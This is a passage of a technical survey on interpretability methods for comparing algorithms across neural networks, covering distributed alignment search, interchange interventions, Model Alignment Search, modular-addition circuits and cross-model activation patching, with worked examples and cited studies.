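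Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to networks trained on the same-or-different task, which the equality circuit with B₁ and B₂ solves. When they looked for both equality relations in the first layer, IIA reached 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the best result from a search through groups of neurons. A rival algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, stayed near 0.5, which is chance. The equality relations also scored about 0.5 in the third layer, presumably because the network had already combined them into an answer. A researcher who tested two copies of the same network, one at the first layer and the other at the third, could therefore conclude that they use different algorithms.

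These scores come from the pairs used to learn the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high. As a control, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search. This control is especially important when comparing networks of different sizes. Maps more flexible than rotations make spurious alignments more likely, so the claim must specify which family of maps is allowed, as in the definitions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

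### A computed value or its ingredients

Network 2 fails the test for x + y at its middle layer but passes at its input. If the researcher replaces both x and y with their source values, the network receives (4, 5, 3), holds (4, 8), and outputs 12. The same swap works on every pair, so the IIA for x + y is 100% even though the network never computes x + y.

Any network that adds correctly will pass this version of the test, for y + z as well as for x + y. A researcher who allows raw inputs as a site would have to conclude that all such networks share both algorithms. Real transformers have many such sites, because their early layers still hold much of the input in separate parts. To support a claim about x + y, a researcher needs to show that the site holds the computed sum, not just the numbers that later layers could add.

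One way to check whether a site holds x + y or the separate inputs is to try swapping only part of it. The sources (4, 5, 9) and (5, 4, 9) have the same x + y and both put 9 in network 1's first slot, so swapping that slot can't transfer x alone. At the input of network 2, the researcher can replace x with 4 from the first source and leave y = 2 and z = 3 unchanged, which gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If x can be replaced without changing y, the site holds the two values separately.

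Geiger, Wu and colleagues used this check to find a real case in a BERT network that decides whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. Using DAS, they found a perfect match in the ninth layer. They then learned a second rotation inside the subspace that appeared to hold the relation between the words, and tried to swap the identity of one word. The swap succeeded on 97% to 98% of pairs, so the subspace stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality networks scored about 0.51, so those networks appear to hold the relation itself.

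Another check is to follow the variables from layer to layer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, with questions such as which month comes six months after August. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, but they could now swap the output month with nearly 100% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network combines the two inputs at that step. A researcher comparing two networks would look for the same change in both.

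Feucht and colleagues also used interventions to decide between two algorithms that give the same answers. The model might add months directly on a 12-month cycle, or it might compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. When they took the state from a question about months and inserted it into a prompt asking for an ordinary sum, the model produced the sum before conversion, such as 14, in over 60% of cases. (This counts outputs that were exactly 100 too high, which they could only partly explain.) Months questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, yet they led to different numbers after the swap, which would not happen if the model worked only on a 12-month cycle. These results support the second algorithm, although earlier researchers had found that the model's activations for months lie on a circle, which seemed to favour the first.

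The reverse swap, from ordinary sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours, gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. That is well short of perfect, though for months the rate was close to the model's accuracy without any intervention.

### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

Few real networks reach an IIA of 100%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret a score of 70%. The algorithm might be a mostly correct account of the network or a completely misleading one.

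GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, without mistakes. DAS was then used to test seven algorithms at each of the network's twelve layers. Each algorithm has one intermediate variable, which is a single number, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. Up to layer 4, each number could be swapped on its own, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, only the total could be swapped. Between those layers, every variable except the total had a partial score. X + Y scored higher than the other sums of two, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right and can combine X with Y before it reaches Z.

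The algorithm with the total as its only variable scored 100% at every layer, including layers where the network had not started adding. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. It fits any site that carries everything that affects the answer, so it is no more informative than the one-step algorithm that all networks with equal outputs share.

To explain the partial scores, Pîslar and colleagues combine algorithms, so that a network can follow one on some inputs and another on the rest. For each algorithm, they record which pairs of inputs can be exchanged successfully. They then find the largest group of inputs on which the average success meets a chosen threshold, assign that group to the algorithm, and repeat with the remaining inputs. Any input left over goes to the trivial model. They define the strength of the hypothesis as the share of inputs explained by something better than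 the trivial model.

In a second experiment, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate 64 logical expressions built from "and", "or" and "not". At a threshold of 100% IIA, the individual algorithms explained at most half of the expressions, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every algorithm and every combination explained all of them, so that threshold could not distinguish between the candidates on this task. The researchers also choose the grouping by looking at which interventions succeeded. This is reasonable when they can list every input, but on a larger task they would need to check the groups on new inputs.

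Two networks can have similar scores for partial fit without sharing the algorithm on any input. If the algorithm fits each network perfectly on half of the inputs, for example, the two halves may not overlap. Researchers should therefore report which inputs the algorithm fits for both networks, as well as a score for each network.

### Modular addition: one algorithm or two?

Two networks can both score perfectly and still compute the algorithm's variables in different ways. Both could hold x + y in the first slot, for example, with one looking up the sum in a table and the other counting upward. Researchers have disagreed about whether such a difference makes them different algorithms in the case of modular addition, where a network must give the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number. Adding hours on a clock face works this way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

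Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on remainders after division by 59 and concluded that the transformers had learned two different algorithms. Both algorithms first place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k, but they differ in the steps that follow.

- **Clock.** The network multiplies coordinates of the two points to obtain the point whose angle is the sum, (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)). It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct c.
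- **Pizza.** The network averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The next layer converts it into |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)), and the score for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only an absolute value, which an MLP can easily build from its threshold units. The Pizza's scores also have a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are, so a Pizza network should be less confident about some pairs than about others with the same sum.

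Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention was fixed to be uniform. When they kept only one circle of its input representation at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention did not show the same dependence on a − b. They also measured how each network's scores responded to small changes in the representations of a and b. A network that only averages its inputs should respond in the same way to a change in either one. The average similarity between the two responses was 99% in the uniform-attention network and 33% in the network with ordinary attention.

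An interchange intervention on the sum a + b cannot show whether these are different algorithms. With only two numbers to add, the sum is the answer, so this is the trivial model again, and every accurate network passes the test. The stated algorithm needs a more specific variable, such as the angle of the sum on one circle immediately after attention.

An ideal Clock holds that angle, but an ideal Pizza does not. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza's state is therefore the same for both pairs, and no map can recover the sum from it, as with (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) in the adding network. Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different values of k, since pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.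 The uniform-attention network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% with three.

The contrast is much smaller one layer later, where both algorithms represent a point in the direction of the sum's angle and differ only in its distance from the centre. An algorithm with the angle as its variable at this later site would fit both networks on most inputs. The difference in distance would have little effect on IIA, which counts only whether the top answer matches. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare the scores of all candidate answers.

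McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both networks follow the same, more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, so they propose that the networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each neuron is active when the answer falls in a group of numbers that are close together on that neuron's circle, and the correct answer is the one that fits the groups on all the circles.

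They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connections level by level and is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a list or a queue. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways to compute the same features.

Their evidence covers many more networks than the original study. In the first layer, nearly all neurons in transformers and simpler networks responded as a sum of two waves, one in a and one in b. Neurons in later transformer layers required more complicated waves. In many of the networks, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. The number of different circles also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus (the number used for division), as their theory predicts. These results support a common description, but replacing a neuron with a good approximation of itself is a weaker test than an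 interchange intervention, because it shows only that the approximation keeps what the network needs, not that changing one named variable has the effect the algorithm predicts.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They took two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each supposed type, and examined the inputs to the neurons just after attention. For a single circle in either network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc. Averaging produces a disc like this, whereas a Clock should produce only the rim of a circle. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks.

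If this is right, the two types agree even at the site where the ideal algorithms differ, but there are reasons to be careful. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the correct answer's score remained among pairs with the same difference a − b. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uniform-attention network scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85. These scores come from ordinary inputs, so the two networks must differ somewhere, even if only in implementation. The months experiment also shows that an algorithm can't be safely inferred from the shape of activations, since Llama had circular representations of months but did its addition another way.

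Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count as equivalent some networks that an interchange intervention would distinguish. One of their designs receives the two numbers side by side and keeps all four coordinates, (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb). They put it in the same family as the disc because adding the two cosines and the two sines gives the disc. A researcher can replace a alone in the four-coordinate state but not in an ideal disc, where the inputs (a, b) and (b, a) give the same state even though replacing the first number in each should lead to different answers. Whether the two designs share an algorithm therefore depends on whether the stated algorithm includes a as a separate variable at that layer.

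An interchange intervention could test the disputed claim about the Clock more directly. A researcher could run the ordinary-attention network on two inputs with the same sum and, just after attention, replace the part of the first input's state that belongs to one circle with the same part from the second. This should change none of the scores in a Clock, whereas in a Pizza the top answer should usually stay the same but the scores should change with the distance between a and b.

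## Exchanging matched variables between two networks

Two networks can each pass an interchange test for x + y even if network 1 stores the sum in a form that network 2 could not use, because each test has its own alignment map and moves values only within one network. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends DAS, which learns a rotation for one network, to a pair of networks. The method, MAS, learns one map for each network so that a researcher can take a variable's value from either network and insert it into the other. Grant presented the method at a workshop in 2025 and was still revising it that October.

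### One map for each network

The researcher freezes both networks, chooses a site in each, and gives each network a scaled rotation R = cQ, where Q is a rotation matrix and c is a single number. Q preserves lengths and angles, and c accounts for the two networks encoding the same variable at different scales. After rotation, a mask D of ones and zeros selects the first k coordinates. These coordinates are the matched subspace, where both networks should hold the same information in the same form.

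Let h₁ be the sender's activation on the source input, and h₂ the receiver's activation on the base input. The intervention gives the receiver a new activation:

ĥ₂ = R₂⁻¹[(1 − D)R₂h₂ + D R₁h₁]

The receiver takes the sender's values inside the matched subspace and keeps its own values outside it. R₂⁻¹ then returns the result to the receiver's original coordinates, and the remaining layers run as usual. When the sender and receiver are the same network, the scale cancels and the formula becomes the DAS swap.

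Suppose two networks must each see some objects and then produce one response for each object. Both store a count of the responses still to come and a phase, which is 0 while objects are appearing and 1 while the network responds. Network 1 stores (count, phase), and network 2 stores (phase, half the count). The source puts network 1 in the state (5, 0), and the base puts network 2 in the state (1, 1.5), which means it has three responses left. R₁ leaves network 1's state unchanged. R₂ rotates network 2's state 90 degrees clockwise and doubles it, which gives (3, −2). Replacing the first coordinate with the 5 from network 1 gives (5, −2), and undoing R₂ gives (1, 2.5). Network 2 is still in its response phase, but it should now produce five more responses.

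The researcher trains R₁ and R₂ together, on swaps in all four directions: from network 1 to network 2, from network 2 to network 1, and within each network. The loss is the average over these directions:

loss = ¼ Σ CE( receiver's output after the swap, expected output )

The sum runs over 1→1, 1→2, 2→1 and 2→2. Grant used 10,000 pairs of inputs for training and held out others for testing. The score for the two networks is the lowest IIA of the four directions, so a failure inside network 1 lowers the score even if transfer from network 1 to network 2 is excellent.

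### Why the sender must pass its own test

Swapping values within a single network helps when comparing two, because it removes much of the freedom that a stitch has. Some changes to an activation have no effect on what the network does next. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call the set of such changes the behavioural null-space. If g₁ denotes the sender's remaining layers, a change n belongs to the null-space when g₁(h + n) = g₁(h) for every activation h in the range under study.

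Now split the sender's activation into a part a that affects its behaviour and a part n that does not, so that h₁ = a + n. A linear stitch W passes on W h₁ = W a + W n. With g₂ for the receiver's remaining layers, the loss for training the stitch is

CE( g₂(W a + W n), label )

This loss does not include the sender's remaining layers, g₁. If n happens to contain the count, training can produce a W that discards a and extracts the count from n. The hybrid then works by using information that the sender never uses, like D₁ in the equality circuit.

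In MAS, the loss includes swaps within network 1, which change its activation only inside the matched subspace. If that subspace lies entirely in the null-space, network 1 still gives its original answer, which is wrong whenever the swap should have changed it. The loss therefore pushes R₁ towards directions that network 1 uses. A matched subspace can still mix directions that a network uses with directions that it ignores, so the within-network swaps reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

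Grant found what may be a real case of this. In the Same-Object task, a network sees a series of identical tokens, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of the same token again. A linear map trained in one direction could transfer the count between two recurrent networks trained on this task, but MAS could not. (A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries everything it remembers in a single activation.)

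To explain the difference, Grant describes a hypothetical network that stores the number of objects seen as z, along with a quantity x that it never uses. The stitch can compute the count as 2z − x if x is the total number of objects and responses so far. After eight objects and three responses, z = 8 and x = 11, so the count is 5. The network has no variable for the count, but a linear map can compute it from the variables it stores. Grant does not claim to have shown that the trained networks work this way.

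Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, had already examined networks trained on this task. Using rotations, they could not find a count that they could swap reliably. When they allowed any invertible linear map, IIA exceeded 95%. But the looser maps scored equally well for a different algorithm, which keeps separate counts of objects and responses and stops when they are equal. Subtracting one of these counts from the other gives the single count, so the two algorithms are easy to confuse. MAS's failure on the Same-Object networks therefore depends on its use of rotations, and a version with looser maps might pass them but give less evidence about which algorithm they follow.

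### One-way and two-way transfer

The best evidence that a sender's map can go wrong comes from leaving some swap directions out of training. Grant wanted to compare artificial networks with brains, where researchers can often record activity but cannot overwrite it. To imitate this, he trained the maps for two artificial networks using only swaps into network 1, so network 2 supplied values but never received any. The maps worked poorly when he then tested swaps into network 2. Training had found directions in network 2's activations from which its information could be read, but writing values into those directions did not control the network. A one-way stitch has the same limitation because it also only reads from the sending network.

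Grant recovered much of the performance by adding a second loss, which needs only recordings from network 2. Suppose a swap should leave network 2 with a count of 5 while it is still being shown objects. The researcher finds activations recorded when network 2 was in that state, and trains the maps to bring the swapped activation close to them. The loss measures both the distance and the angle between the swapped and recorded activations. This works only if the researcher knows which variables matter and can label the recordings with their values.

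Two-way transfer also matters because one network may have lost information that the other keeps, which is the reason Almudévar and Ortega gave for stitching in both directions. If network 1 stores a number and network 2 stores only whether it is even, network 1 can supply the information network 2 needs, but not the reverse.

### Why the swap covers only part of the activation

A full stitch replaces the receiver's entire activation, including any information that would conflict with the new value, so the receiver only has to continue from the state the stitch produces. In a subspace swap, the new count has to work with the information that remains in the receiver's activation, such as the phase. If the receiver also stores the old count outside the matched subspace and uses that copy, the two values will conflict.

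Grant, Goodman and McClelland had a similar problem with a small recurrent network whose activation has 20 neurons. When they replaced the values of two neurons that closely followed the count with their values from another sequence, the network behaved as the algorithm predicted on only 39.9% of trials. Its mistakes had no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one. Either the network's behavior did not depend on those two neurons, or the other eighteen still carried enough of the old count to interfere.

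The difference also appears in how many dimensions each method needs. Grant found that stitching between recurrent counting networks was nearly perfect with a rank-2 map, while DAS and MAS needed about four dimensions. Rank 2 is roughly as expected, since a count and a phase are enough to finish the task. A stitch can read those two numbers from any directions and write them to any others, but a rotation has to read and write along the same directions, so the matched subspace presumably needs room for every direction through which the old values could still affect the output. Using the rank of a working stitch as the size of the shared code would therefore have underestimated it here by about half.

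The size of the mask matters a great deal. If D selects every coordinate, the formula reduces to ĥ₂ = R₂⁻¹R₁h₁, which is an ordinary stitch restricted to scaled rotations. Swaps within each network then replace one whole activation with another from the same network, so they are bound to succeed when the goal is to transfer everything. A large mask comes close to this case. In an earlier version of his study, Grant set the mask to half the dimensions of the smaller network. For most of his networks this meant 24 out of 48, far more than the four that later turned out to be enough. Researchers can also learn the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) does this for a single network with a mask whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1 during training.

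Rotations add a further restriction because they preserve shape. If one network spaces the numbers 1 to 20 evenly along a line and another puts the larger numbers closer together, no scaled rotation will match them, even though both networks store the count. MAS, like stitching, can therefore fail because the two networks use different formats.

### Counting networks

Grant's main experiments used networks trained to count from 1 to 20 objects. In the Multi-Object task, the objects are three kinds of token, and the network responds with a separate token. Grant compared two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, with two-layer transformers. All reached at least 99.99% accuracy. A swap counted as successful only if the network then produced the right number of responses and stopped at the right point, which is much harder to do by luck than getting one classification right.

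MAS could generally transfer everything relevant to behaviour between recurrent networks. It could also transfer the count alone between GRUs that differed only in their random starting point, provided both had learned the Multi-Object task. It failed to transfer the count when either GRU had learned the Same-Object task, which agrees with the earlier tests of single networks. The Same-Object networks were just as accurate, so MAS revealed a difference that accuracy did not, as a useful comparison should.

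Similarity and causal transfer differed most clearly in transformers. Grant measured similarity with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the differences between pairs of activations within each network, then correlates the two sets of differences. For two transformers trained on the Multi-Object task, RSA gave 0.80 after the first layer, but MAS reached an IIA of only 0.108 there. Similarity scores also exceeded causal transfer in comparisons between recurrent networks and transformers.

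Grant, Goodman and McClelland took a transformer partway through one sequence and replaced the whole activation at its latest token with one from another sequence. A network that keeps a running count there should then continue as if it were in the other sequence. The replacement had little effect on their shallow transformers, because these recompute the count from the earlier tokens at every step. They add 1 for each object, subtract 1 for each response, and stop when the total is 0. The researchers also proved that transformers without enough attention layers must go back to earlier tokens to solve such tasks. A recurrent network cannot do this, because it has only its current activation to work from.

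So MAS has no stored count to exchange between two transformers, even when both follow the same procedure. At the input layer, where each token has its value of 1 or −1, Grant obtained an IIA of 0.978. For example, after two objects and one response, changing the value of that response from −1 to 1 should make the transformer produce three more responses instead of one. This swap is close to editing the input, so its success is little evidence about the algorithm by itself. The low score at the first layer arose because the researcher tried to exchange a variable that neither transformer has at that site, so it does not mean that the two work differently.

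The gap between similarity and transfer also appears outside counting. *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) cites two later studies that found it in language models. In one, transfer succeeded for only one of three pairs of models, although all three had comparable similarity scores.

These experiments used few networks. The earlier version of Grant's study trained two networks for each task, so a comparison within one task and architecture rested on a single pair. Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained five networks for most conditions. They found that wider GRUs tended to have higher IIA than narrower ones, so a low score may reflect a network's size rather than its algorithm. They also found that swaps of the count failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. An average over all pairs of inputs can hide this, especially since small numbers are more common in the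 training of both the networks and the alignment map.

### Exchanging everything or one named variable

The expected outputs determine what MAS tests. In the version Grant calls "Full", the researcher wants to transfer everything that affects behaviour, so the receiver should continue exactly as the sender would have. The sender's own outputs can therefore serve as labels, and nobody has to propose an algorithm. To exchange only the count, the researcher has to know what the receiver should output given the sender's count and the receiver's own phase. Neither network has produced that output, so the labels have to come from an algorithm with a variable for the count, as in DAS.

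The adding networks show how much this choice matters. Halfway through, network 1 holds (x + y, z) = (9, 9) for the source input (4, 5, 9), and network 2 holds (x, y + z) = (1, 5) for the base input (1, 2, 3). The table shows the results of moving values from network 1 into network 2.

| Value moved | State of network 2 afterwards | Output | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything relevant, the total | (7, 11) | 18 | 18 |
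| x + y, into the first slot | (9, 5) | 14 | 12 |
| x + y, into the second slot | (1, 9) | 10 | 12 |

To move the total, each map rotates its network's state by 45 degrees, so that one coordinate depends only on the sum of the two slots and the other only on their difference. Swapping the sum coordinate gives network 2 a sum of 18 and leaves its difference at −4, so its state becomes (7, 11). This works for every pair of inputs and in all four directions, and the matched subspace has only one dimension. Two networks that do their additions in different orders therefore get a perfect score from the Full version, even with two-way transfer, within-network swaps and a small mask. If the researcher specifies x + y as the variable to match, the score is low for any choice of maps, because network 2 fails the test even when the swap is between two of its own runs.

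The Full version is a stricter kind of stitching. It rules out values that the sender never uses, but it shares the weakness of the trivial model that Pîslar and colleagues found to fit GPT-2 at every layer. It would probably also pass some of the pairs in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. On images where colour and digit always go together, a network that names the colour and a network that names the digit could exchange their predicted classes near the output. Each network would use its own class code, so each could pass the within-network test. Clustered noise could not pass that test because it has no remaining layers to run it on.

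Grant used the Full version on language models, for which finding a complete algorithm is not feasible. He started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on its own model's outputs. He fine-tuned copies of it on either toxic or nontoxic text, and each copy then generated 64-token continuations of 1,000 short passages. Grant built 10,000 swaps from these continuations and trained the maps so that the receiver would produce the sender's text. Because a transformer can use information from earlier tokens, he swapped the matched subspace at every position up to the chosen point.

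The experiment was meant to test whether models of the same kind, toxic or nontoxic, were more alike than models of different kinds. It extends MAS to models far larger than the counting networks, but its labels don't separate toxicity from grammar, topic or anything else that helps determine the next token. Because all the copies started from the same weights, it also gives little evidence about whether the method could align models trained separately.

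Exchanging a named variable allows more specific conclusions. Grant used this method to compare networks that counted objects for different purposes. Some had to produce one response per object, some the remainder after dividing the count by 4, and some the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. For seven objects, the correct numbers of responses are 7, 3 and 6. He found that the networks' codes for number differed across the three tasks.

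One possible reason is that the tasks require different distinctions. A network whose task requires only the remainder could represent three objects and seven objects identically, and then it could not pass a count of 7 to the other network. A network that keeps the full count has enough information to supply the remainder, although a rotation might not be able to extract it.

Another comparison used GRUs trained on arithmetic, which read how many operations to expect, then a starting number, and work through the operations one by one, as in 4 + 3 = 7, 7 + 11 = 18, 18 − 5 = 13. MAS could exchange the number of operations remaining with the count from the Multi-Object GRUs. It was less successful at exchanging the running result (7, 18, 13) with that count.

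Grant takes this as a sign that the GRUs represent numbers differently for arithmetic than for counting. But much of the difference in transfer came from range, since the number of remaining operations never exceeds 10 while results go up to 20. When Grant restricted the results to between 1 and 10, they transferred much better, though still not as well as the number of remaining operations. The evidence for two kinds of number code is therefore weaker than the original comparison suggests.

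### A shared value with a different history

The successful exchange between the two tasks also illustrates that MAS does not test whether two networks obtain a value in the same way. A Multi-Object GRU reaches a count of 5 by processing objects one at a time, while an arithmetic GRU can read the number of operations directly from a token at the start of its sequence. Both then reduce the number step by step to zero, and a value from one works in the other because they share this later use of it.

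MAS takes the activations h₁ and h₂ as the networks produced them, changes part of h₂, and measures the effect on later computation. It doesn't intervene on the layers that produced h₁ and h₂, so an exchange of x + y can succeed on every pair even if one network looks up the sum and the other counts up to it.

Researchers can narrow the gap by testing several variables at several depths. For example, they could try to exchange x + y at an earlier layer as well as the final total of x, y and z. For the two adding networks, the total would pass but x + y would fail, showing that the networks differ somewhere before the total. Repeating the Full version at more layers would not help, because the total can already be exchanged at the middle layer.

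Passing the test at each layer separately does not show that one variable produces the next. Suppose two networks pass for x + y at one layer and for the total at a later one. A researcher could move x + y from network 1 into network 2, let network 2 run to the later layer, and read the total there using that layer's alignment map. With x + y = 9 from the source and z = 3 from the base, the matched coordinates should be close to their usual values in network 2 when the total is 12. If the final output is right but these coordinates have not changed, the new value reached the output by some other path, and the proposed chain from x + y to the total is wrong.

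For the counting task, a natural chain goes from a token's value to the stored count to the point where the network stops. Changing a token's value should change when the network stops, whether it is a recurrent network or a transformer. In a recurrent network, the change should also appear in the count stored after that token, and replacing that count should override the effect of all earlier tokens. Grant's transformers would fail these tests of the stored count.

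The result also depends on how long the researcher runs the network after a swap. Near its output, even a transformer of this kind must represent whether to respond again or stop. A swap there could change the next token as predicted, so a test that scored only that token might match the transformer with a recurrent network. One token later, the transformer would add up the earlier tokens again and return to its original total, while the recurrent network would continue from the new count.

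A chain of matched variables cannot cover every step of the computation. Two networks that agree on x + y and on the total could still differ in how they compute x + y from x, y and z, or the total from x + y. Each additional variable leaves less of the computation unexamined, but the researcher has to name the variable, find a site for it in both networks, and learn another pair of maps.

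## Patching one network's activations into another

To train MAS, a researcher must know what the receiver should output after every swap. Cross-model activation patching needs no such training. The researcher runs the sender on an input, records its activation at some site, translates it if necessary, writes it into the receiver's run, and observes the receiver's output. The site can be a single attention head at one token or a whole layer at every token.

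### One input or two

Researchers give both networks the same input to find where the networks differ. Usually the sender is better at some task, and they look for sites where its activations improve the receiver's answers. To test whether information about the sender's input carries over to the receiver, they use different inputs, which makes the experiment an interchange intervention with its source run in another network. For example, the sender's input might be a sentence about France and the receiver's a sentence about Japan, and researchers check whether the patch moves the receiver's answer towards France.

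Patching the whole state between runs on the same input reveals little if the networks already give the same answers. For the input (1, 2, 3), the first adding network holds (3, 3) halfway through and the second holds (1, 5). If the researcher overwrites the second network's whole state with (3, 3), it outputs 6, as it would have without the patch. Overwriting only its first slot gives (3, 5) and an output of 8, which shows that the first slot holds different quantities in the two networks. To compare networks that give the same answers, a researcher therefore has to patch only part of the state or use different inputs.

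### Models fine-tuned from one base

Activations can usually be patched between two models fine-tuned from the same base without translation, because both models started from the same weights and a given direction in their activations tends to keep its meaning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching for such models, with both models given the same input.

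They studied the language model Llama-7B and fine-tuned versions of it, some made by other researchers and some by themselves. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama got 66% right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although their training had no obvious connection with boxes.

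Prakash and colleagues had already found groups of attention heads that perform most of this computation. Some heads detect the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and a third group uses it to fetch the object. The researchers replaced the outputs of each group in Llama with the outputs of the same heads in a fine-tuned model. Replacing the outputs of the fetching heads alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Replacing those of the heads that pass on the position also improved its accuracy substantially.

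The fetching heads write the object almost directly into the prediction, so replacing them comes close to copying a better answer. The improvement from the position heads is better evidence of a shared computation, because Llama's own fetching heads had to use the position they received. Prakash and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models could have encoded this information in different directions or at a different scale. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, at least for this task.

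Patching a fine-tuned model's activation into the base model shows where the better information is available, which may not be where fine-tuning changed the model. Suppose fine-tuning changes only a head in layer 3, and a head in layer 10 passes on that head's output. Patching the later head's activation will improve the base model even though the later head has the same weights in both models. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore copy a component's weights into the base model instead of its activation, so in this example copying the later head's weights would have no effect.

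They measure the effect as a share of the gap between the models:

recovery = (patched base − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

They applied this to instruction following. The quantity in the formula was how closely an internal state pointed in a direction associated with following instructions. The most important weights were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed information from the early layers. A researcher who patched only activations could have mistaken the middle layers for the source of the change.

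### Hybrids that behave like neither model

Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread* that a patched model often does not fall between the two originals, although the recovery formula suggests it should. He compared base models with checkpoints saved during post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. One task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German textbook summary.

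Laubrock calculated sensitivity (d′) from how strongly a model favoured the answer "AI" for each text. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a negative value means the model favoured "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts. For Apertus, a model with 8 billion parameters, d′ was 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and −0.04 after it. For OLMo 2, another open model, d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50.

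In his prompts, the text came first, followed by the question and a cue for the answer. He exchanged activations between the two checkpoints after layer 16 of 32, either at the text's positions or at the positions after it. The table gives d′ for Apertus.

| Positions replaced | Fine-tuned model with base activations | Base model with fine-tuned activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
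| The text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Positions after the text | 0.41 | −0.42 |

By the middle of the network, the difference between the checkpoints evidently lay in the positions after the text. But the last value is far below either model's own score, so some of the patch's effect must come from combining the two models. Their scores differ by 0.47, and the patch lowered the base model's score by 0.85, so the recovery formula gives about 180%.

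Laubrock found the same thing when he joined the lower layers of one checkpoint directly to the upper layers of the other. This is stitching without a trained map, equivalent to patching every position at one layer. Base Apertus scored 0.73 with only its first layer taken from the fine-tuned model, better than either original, and −0.50 with its first eight layers taken from it, worse than either. Six of the 18 Apertus hybrids and four of the 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of the two originals.

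As a control, he joined the same checkpoints on a task that fine-tuning had barely affected, judging whether factual statements were true. The hybrids went outside the range by at most 0.02 for Apertus and 0.08 for OLMo 2, so joining two checkpoints does not always disturb the result. However, both models were good at this task, whereas their authorship judgments were close to chance, where a slight disturbance can change the order of the texts. Laubrock notes that a fairer control, which he did not run, would be a task near chance that fine-tuning had left unchanged. Still, being near chance is not enough to produce the effect. The models also had little success on short chat messages, yet no joined hybrid fell outside the range there.

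A second experiment gives clearer results because the models differed more. The base models were bad at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and fine-tuning largely corrected this. In OLMo 2, d′ rose from 0.34 to 3.09. When Laubrock patched the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations into the base model for only the words of the statement, the base model gained 82% of that improvement. Its upper layers could therefore use the new encoding without any fine-tuning. In Apertus, patching the statement never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, while patching the positions after it transferred 96% at layer 10.

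The two models therefore improved at the same task through changes that first appeared in different places. This does not establish that they now use different algorithms, because by layer 10 the positions after the statement have already gathered information from it. A patch there transfers both that information and anything computed at those positions.

### Translating between separately trained models

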